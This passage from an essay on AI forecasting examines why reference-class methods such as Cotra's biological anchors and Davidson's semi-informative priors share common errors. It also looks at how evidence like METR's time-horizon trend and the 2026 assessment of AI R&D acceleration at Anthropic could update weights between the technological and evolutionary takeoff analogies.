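Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10 per cent and put most of the rest on the three brain-like networks. The combined forecast had a median in the early 2050s. Her evolution anchor estimates how much computation would be enough to produce intelligence. It differs from the evolutionary analogy in the takeoff debate and doesn't indicate whether AI's abilities will jump.

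The Biological Anchors report was influential. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, cite a 2023 survey in which it was the source people most often deferred to on AI timelines, apart from their own inside views. Critics gave the evolution anchor a lot of attention. Ahuja and Schmidt estimated an upper limit from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun, and got 2 × 10⁴⁰ or 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations, depending on how efficiently living things turn energy into computation. Ege Erdil argued that the figure might need to rise as high as 10⁴⁷, in case intelligence evolved only by luck. Marius Hobbhahn would have cut the anchor's weight to 3 per cent.

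None of these changes would have moved the median much. If all the probability from the evolution anchor lies above the median, raising the anchor to 10⁴⁷ doesn't change the median, and dropping the anchor lowers the median only to the original 45th percentile.

In February 2026, Alexander revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that the choice of anchors had hardly mattered. The highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, so the average was close to the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-like network that can handle tasks lasting hours to days. Using that anchor alone gives almost the same result. Alexander can't tell whether the method worked as intended or Cotra was lucky. Either way, the weighting added little to the central forecast, as Steinhardt also found when he forecast book sales.

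### The error that every anchor shared

The kind of advanced AI Cotra described has not arrived, so her forecast has no final score yet. But her median in the 2050s now looks about 20 years too late. Alexander puts most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra had moved her forecast to 2040 by 2022.

Alexander traces most of the error to the growth of effective compute, which is the computation available for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Cotra's assumptions implied that it would grow 3.6-fold a year, but John Crox, using data from the research group Epoch, found that it had grown about 10.7-fold a year. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper, but she left out the trend towards longer training runs. Her largest mistake was to assume that algorithms would become 30 per cent more efficient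 each year, when the real figure was about 200 per cent. By these numbers, physical computing power alone grew as fast as she had expected effective compute to grow.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition systems, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 68 per cent a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise a system that doesn't exist yet. Even without this adjustment, total growth would have been only about 4.7-fold a year. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 system was an easy task.

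All the anchors used the same growth rate, so averaging them could not correct an error in that rate. The table illustrates this with a simplified version that has three equally weighted anchors. The gap is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute that each anchor requires, and the last two columns show how long closing it takes at each growth rate.

| Anchor | Gap | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
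|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 14.4 | 7.8 |
| Central | 12 | 21.6 | 11.7 |
| High | 16 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| Average | 12 | 21.6 | 11.7 |

Suppose the central anchor is right and actual growth is 10.7-fold, which makes the true answer 11.7 years. A forecaster who knows the growth rate gets an answer 3.9 years too early from the low anchor and 3.9 years too late from the high one, and these separate errors cancel in the average. A forecaster who assumes 3.6-fold growth gets an average 9.9 years too late, which is no better than using the central anchor alone.

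The low anchor would then come closest, missing by 2.7 years, because its error in the gap partly offsets the error in the growth rate. Someone who chose weights based on the outcome would favour the low anchor and might never discover that the growth rate was wrong.

More reference classes help only with the separate errors. If each of *n* equally weighted classes has an independent error with standard deviation *s*, and all of them share another error with standard deviation *c*, the typical error of the average is

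√(*c*² + *s*²/*n*)

If *s* is 6 years and *c* is 8 years, a single class typically misses by 10 years, an average of four classes by 8.5, and an average of a hundred by 8.0.

Shared errors can also make a forecaster overconfident, because the spread between the anchors doesn't reflect them. Cotra's model put the chance of AI arriving as early as today's median forecast below 10 per cent. Hobbhahn had pointed out that it used fixed values for algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices. In the simplified example, a forecaster who assumes 3.6-fold growth gets no answer below 14.4 years. One who treats the growth rates as equally likely gets six equally likely answers, from 7.8 to 28.8 years, including the true one. Uncertainty about an input that all the classes use deserves as much attention as the weights.

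David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's retrospective, found another problem with a shared input, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that AI was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph noticed that most of these comparisons had little to do with the AI algorithms of 2020 and would have given almost the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Over 20 years, algorithms become about 190 times more efficient if they improve by 30 per cent a year, and about 3.5 billion times more efficient if they improve by 200 per cent a year. An estimate that barely changes over such a period can't reliably measure where AI stood in 2020. The problem affects all three brain-like anchors, which had most of the weight, so correcting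 the growth rate may not be enough to repair the forecast.

Yudkowsky had objected to the report for a different reason. He expected researchers to find new ways of using computation that would make the calculation irrelevant. Since 2024, AI systems have improved partly by doing more computation while answering questions. Alexander thinks this change was too small to explain much of the error. Yudkowsky considers it the kind of change he had in mind, even though it still relies on deep learning. If he is right, the anchors also shared an assumption about how AI would use computation, and another anchor with the same assumption would not have helped.

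### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson used reference classes more directly in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, two years before his report on takeoff speeds. He asked what probability someone would give to AI matching humans in all areas if they knew only when research began, how much effort had gone into it, and that it had not yet succeeded. He called the resulting probabilities semi-informative priors.

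Davidson treated each year of research since 1956 as an attempt that could succeed or fail. If the chance of success in the first year was *f*, then after *n* years of failure the chance in the next year is

1 / (1/*f* + *n*)

Laplace's rule of succession sets *f* to one half. That would be far too optimistic for a hard technology, so Davidson used several reference classes to choose a better value, including technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, technologies that transformed work and society, and well-known mathematical conjectures. Kokotajlo cites this work as a real use of reference classes.

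The classes gave different values, and Davidson judged that *f* was probably between 1/1000 and 1/100, with a central figure of 1/300. If AI research had failed in each of the 64 years from 1956 to 2019, the chance of success in the next 16 years would be 1.5 per cent with the lowest value, 4.2 per cent with the central one and 8.9 per cent with the highest. Davidson also counted attempts by research labour or computation instead of years. Taking these versions together, he put the chance of success by 2036 at about 8 per cent.

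It is too early to score this forecast, and a success before 2036 would not prove that 8 per cent was unreasonable. But its structure has the same weakness as Cotra's. The reference classes affect only the value of *f*. Counting by years gives a year in the 1960s, with a handful of researchers, the same weight as a year in which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars, whichever reference class supplies *f*. Davidson's other ways of counting therefore guarded against this problem better than another reference class would have.

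Takeoff forecasts based on different reference classes can share errors too. Suppose the evolutionary analogy suggests that AI needs only one tenfold increase in effective compute to go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them, while the technological analogy suggests seven. Without any speed-up from AI's own research, takeoff would last 1.8 or 12.6 years if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and 1.0 or 6.8 years if it grew 10.7-fold. A forecaster who used the lower growth rate when the higher one was correct would make both estimates almost twice as long as they should be, however they weighted the two analogies.

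## Whether evidence can change the weights

Forecasters could start with rough weights on the two analogies and correct them as events unfold. But if no observation before takeoff could change the weights, the forecaster has avoided choosing between the analogies, because a weight of 0.5 will be no more informative just before takeoff than it is today.

### What a year of smooth progress shows

Suppose a forecaster gives each analogy a weight of 0.5, and thinks a year of smooth progress has a probability of 0.9 on the technological analogy and 0.6 on the evolutionary one. The year turns out to be smooth. By Bayes' rule, which also drives Bayesian model averaging, the new weight on technology is

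(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

With the earlier invented probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 for a jump at takeoff, the combined forecast falls only from 45 to 38 per cent. A year with a jump, which had a probability of 0.1 under the technology class and 0.4 under the evolution class, would have raised the weight on evolution to 0.8 and the combined forecast to 66 per cent.

Smooth years have little effect on the weights because someone who expects a threshold in AI also expects ordinary progress until AI reaches it. The 0.6 therefore depends on when AI might reach the threshold. For example, the forecaster might give AI a one in three chance of reaching it this year, rule out smooth progress if it does, and otherwise give a smooth year a probability of 0.9, as on the technological analogy. The overall probability of a smooth year is then two thirds of 0.9, or 0.6.

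The table shows the weight on technology after one, two and three smooth years, for three beliefs about the threshold.

| Arrival of the threshold, on the evolutionary analogy | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain within three years, each equally likely | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| A one in three chance every year | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Only at takeoff itself | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

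Under the belief in the last row, smooth progress can never change the weights. The belief could still be true, because two theories can make the same predictions until the event on which they differ. But a forecaster who holds it should admit that the weights are a starting judgement that evidence won't improve. A forecaster who starts with the belief in the first row and postpones the threshold after two smooth years has switched to another row's belief to protect the analogy.

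### The search for predictions in 2021

Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky ran into this difficulty in September 2021, when they discussed what each side expected to see before takeoff. Christiano said that he expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, solar panels and nearly everything else, and that Yudkowsky seemed to expect it to develop like nuclear weapons. He then suggested that Yudkowsky might think they both expected AI to look like other technologies in the near future and disagreed only about where that led.

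Yudkowsky's replies mostly fit that description. He expected advanced AI to differ from coal, nuclear weapons or biology, but only above some level of ability. He said that having 95 per cent of the technology needed to build a self-replicating organism does not give you even 10 per cent of the impact. He thought OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had few uses because it was not quite complete, like a self-driving car that handles 99 per cent of road situations. Christiano wanted a "before-end-of-days prediction" about how AI would start to look different, and complained that Yudkowsky had none.

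They also disagreed about past events. Yudkowsky noted that shares of companies connected with Evergrande, a Chinese property developer in financial trouble, swung sharply weeks after he had first read about its problems. He argued that if even stock markets react late and suddenly, wise investment can't be relied on to make AI's economic effects early and smooth. Christiano noted that the market had fallen 1.5 per cent over a weekend after drifting down 2.5 per cent in the previous two weeks, and invited readers to draw whatever lesson they liked.

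Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found one question on which they gave different probabilities, whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent and Christiano about 8. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Someone who had trusted the two equally should then have given Yudkowsky a weight of at least two thirds. This is a real update from a prediction made in advance, but it is much better evidence about how fast AI was improving than about whether progress comes in jumps, because a smooth, steep curve would also have reached gold by 2025.

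### Computer Go and the choice of measure

Supporters of the technological analogy can also avoid contrary evidence by looking for a measure on which an apparent jump disappears. Yudkowsky made this complaint about Go, the board game at which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Many people saw the victory as a jump, but Christiano thought the jump was modest. Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980, where a stone is a step in playing strength based on the handicaps that weaker players receive. An early AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the best programs of four years earlier, and extra computing power accounted for about one of those stones. The self-taught version that followed gained roughly eight more.

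Yudkowsky was suspicious of using stones as a measure of progress when the obvious measure was Elo, a rating based on game results. He worried that somebody had searched the past for a "hindsightful metric" that made progress look predictable. More generally, he thought people who like smooth graphs can always find industries that have them. He said that a graph of destruction per dollar across the whole weapons industry could even make the atomic bomb look like business as usual.

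Christiano answered that he used "stone" to mean a fixed difference in Elo, and that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. He said no one had cherry-picked the smooth examples, because people had looked at every case they could find. He asked Yudkowsky for a technology other than nuclear weapons that had made the kind of sudden impact Yudkowsky expected from AI. Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. Christiano replied that aeroplanes had to improve a great deal before they mattered, and that as they improved, work on them became a large and more predictable industry.

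These are good replies to the charge of hindsight, but Christiano's own estimates show that even a fair graph leaves a lot of room for judgment. He first put Go five or six years ahead of its earlier trend. When he recalculated in Elo points, he got 3,200 points of progress since 2012, against an earlier pace of about 200 a year. That is 16 years of progress in about 5, or 11 years ahead, before subtracting something for hardware and inflated ratings. He moved to seven to nine years, then settled on about ten. AI Impacts counts a gap as a discontinuity only if it is at least ten years, so his final estimate would qualify but his first would not.

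A broad measure can also make both analogies predict the same thing. Yudkowsky expects world output to grow smoothly until very late, partly because it combines many separate products, so smooth growth gives him no reason to change his mind. Christiano's economic test will distinguish the two views only once growth has begun to accelerate sharply.

Measures of AI ability also lack a good vertical axis, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*. One extra degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat, but one extra point on an AI test may mean a small or an enormous improvement in ability. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not whether the difference is large. If Lewis is right, no measure will show whether ability itself is rising smoothly. Forecasters can still agree to predict a particular score, as long as they choose it before they see the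 results.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. If a system succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people an hour, its time horizon is one hour. METR (2026) described the trend from 2019 to 2025 as smooth, with the longest horizon doubling about every 7 months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. By then, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

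Whether this is a break in the trend depends on how it is measured. A doubling time of 7 months means growth of about 3.3-fold a year, and one of 3.6 months means tenfold, so progress has sped up a great deal when measured by annual growth. AI Impacts would instead measure how far ahead of the old trend a year of the new growth puts AI, which is only 11 months. Even a small discontinuity would require a ten-year lead. To gain that lead within a single year, the horizon would have to grow about 475,000-fold, from one hour to more than 200 years of full-time work. With a threshold this high, almost no evidence would count against the technological analogy.

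A forecaster who chooses the doubling time as evidence still has to decide what each analogy implies about it. The table gives three readings of the analogies, with the probability under each analogy that the doubling time would fall below four months by the end of 2026. The numbers are invented, and the analogies start with equal weights.

| Reading | Technology | Evolution | New weight on evolution |
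|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies keep to their trends, so faster progress suggests a threshold is near | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Both analogies allow any steady rate before the threshold | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Useful products attract investment and speed technology up, while evolution implies little change before the threshold | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.33 |

Each reading is defensible, so someone who chooses one after seeing the result can raise the weight, lower it, or leave it unchanged, as they prefer. The finding would have been a fair test only if the forecaster had written down one row beforehand.

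Some people did write down forecasts, though not for the two analogies. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon any AI would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of less than about 15 and a one in five chance of more than about 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and she decided she had been much too conservative. But the 95 per cent interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate could not show whether AI had already passed 40 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. The 27 hours in the November report come from different tasks, so they don't settle her forecast either.

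The doubling time is safer to predict than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

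Even if the doubling time is stable, each doubling may not be an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A leap on METR's graph within that range could come from a small improvement, which is roughly what supporters of the evolutionary analogy say happened to apes.

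Other measures give different results for the same period. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared rival curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit, and found an acceleration on three of four measures. Those three mostly test programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. METR's newer tasks include some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

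Data from inside AI companies suggest a larger gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at tasks that AI systems complete 80 per cent of the time. Estimates that convert general test scores into METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its research work and 41 times as long as Google's. From June to October, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the projections. A forecaster who chose Naam's measure might have seen little acceleration in 2026, while one who chose METR's would have seen a great deal.

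### Faster progress at Anthropic

The other November report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is more directly relevant to takeoff because it concerns AI's effect on AI research. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is an index that combines many tests, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

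Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, puts the figure between 1.1 and 2.9, depending on how the tests are analysed, and at 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

A forecaster who takes the technological analogy to mean that trends continue would not have expected this finding, but it fits Christiano's version of the analogy well. In 2021 he argued that AI would get continuously better at improving AI, and he asked why AI that could do research by itself should go from almost no progress to very rapid progress all at once. A period in which AI doubles the pace while people still take part is the sort of intermediate stage he expected. Such a period fits Yudkowsky's view less well, though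 he could treat it as the last stretch before the threshold. The finding therefore seems to slightly favour gradual change, even though it makes a fast takeoff look more likely than it did a year ago.

The apparent shape of the curve also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding the models that Anthropic had not released rules this out and shows a general acceleration. Outsiders could thus have counted a jump as evidence for the evolution reference class, while Anthropic's staff, with more data, saw a smooth curve. A forecaster can prevent this kind of dispute, which also arose over Go, by stating beforehand whether unreleased models count.

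Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had expected no substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had earlier noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than the historical trend, but without very large jumps. The larger-than-expected speed-up in 2026 gave these forecasters good reason to revise their estimates of speed. But none of them had linked a particular speed-up to either analogy, so there is no agreed way to change the weights in response.

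Outside forecasters also can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Without it, forecasters have to estimate how likely METR was to reach its published conclusion if each analogy were right, which is a weaker basis for changing the weights than estimating how likely the evidence itself was.

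The report may matter more for an input that both analogies share, as the growth of computing and algorithms did in the biological anchors forecast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. She assumes research output depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so it rises with the square root of each. If computing power is unchanged, labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive (2² to 3²). New improvements also get harder to find, which raises her rough figure to 10. Anthropic staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

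She argues that if those gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A forecaster who accepts this argument should expect takeoff sooner under both analogies, but might leave the weights between them at 0.5. The argument also offers a better test than the November findings. Anthropic's rate of progress should keep rising during 2027 if the gains compound, but level off if chips or good ideas are lacking.

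### What to state in advance

To make a combination testable, a forecaster must state the reference classes, the measure, the weights, the probability of each possible result on each class, and the scoring rule before the results arrive. The example below uses METR's time horizon over the next twelve months, measured on a fixed set of tasks and only for public models. A jump means that one model's horizon is at least eight times the previous longest. This threshold exceeds the upper margin of error on METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was a factor of 5.5. The probabilities are again invented.

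| Result after a year | Technology | Evolution | Combined forecast | New weight on evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jump, doubling time over 5 months | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| No jump, doubling time of 3 to 5 months | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| No jump, doubling time under 3 months | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.40 |
| Jump | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.80 |

This combination barely passes the test. The forecaster puts an 87.5 per cent probability on the weight on evolution ending the year between 0.4 and 0.5, and only a jump would move it much. The forecaster would learn more from several measures, or from several years, provided they don't all rise and fall together.

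The scoring rule is necessary because Bayes' rule only compares the classes on the list. If an event had a probability of 0.02 on technology and 0.01 on evolution, its occurrence raises the weight on technology to two thirds, although both forecasts were very poor. A score would show this, especially if the forecaster also scored a simple alternative, such as assuming that last year's trend continues. Under the squared-error rule, summed over the four results, lower scores are better. A jump would give the combined forecast a score of 1.09, compared with 0.92 for evolution alone and 1.29 for technology alone. A doubling time of 3 to 5 months without a jump would give 0.34 for the combined forecast, 0.42 for evolution and 0.29 for technology. Over many rounds, the scores would show whether combining the analogies had been worth the effort.

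The fairest method would be to have a supporter of each analogy fill in its column. Supporters might disagree with the forecaster about what their analogy implies, but they could not revise the column afterwards. A supporter of the evolution analogy who thinks AI will show no sign of a threshold until takeoff would copy the technology column into the evolution column. No result in the table could then change the weights, and everyone could see this before the year began.
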